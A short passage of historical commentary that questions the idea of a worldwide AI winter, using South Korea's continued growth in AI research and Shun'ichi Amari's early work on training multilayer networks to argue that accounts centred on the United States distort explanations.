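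South Korea is a problem for accounts of a worldwide AI winter. AI publications and funding kept rising there after the American expert systems boom collapsed, as Haigh acknowledges. The usual dates of the winter therefore apply mainly to the United States. South Korean researchers could buy computers on the same international market, so a general hardware limit cannot easily explain why the field shrank in the United States and grew in South Korea. The comparison would be stronger with figures for both countries, since a field that starts small can grow rapidly more easily.

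Neglecting other countries can also distort explanations that stress algorithms. Shun'ichi Amari published his 1967 proposal for training multilayer networks in English, but his simulations of such a network appeared in a Japanese book the following year. A historian who follows only the leading American laboratories might conclude that nobody had thought of a way to train these networks before the 1980s. If the idea already existed, the historian has to explain why it spread so slowly. Language can be only part of the answer, since the first paper was in English, so reputation and funding become more important than the difficulty of inventing the method.
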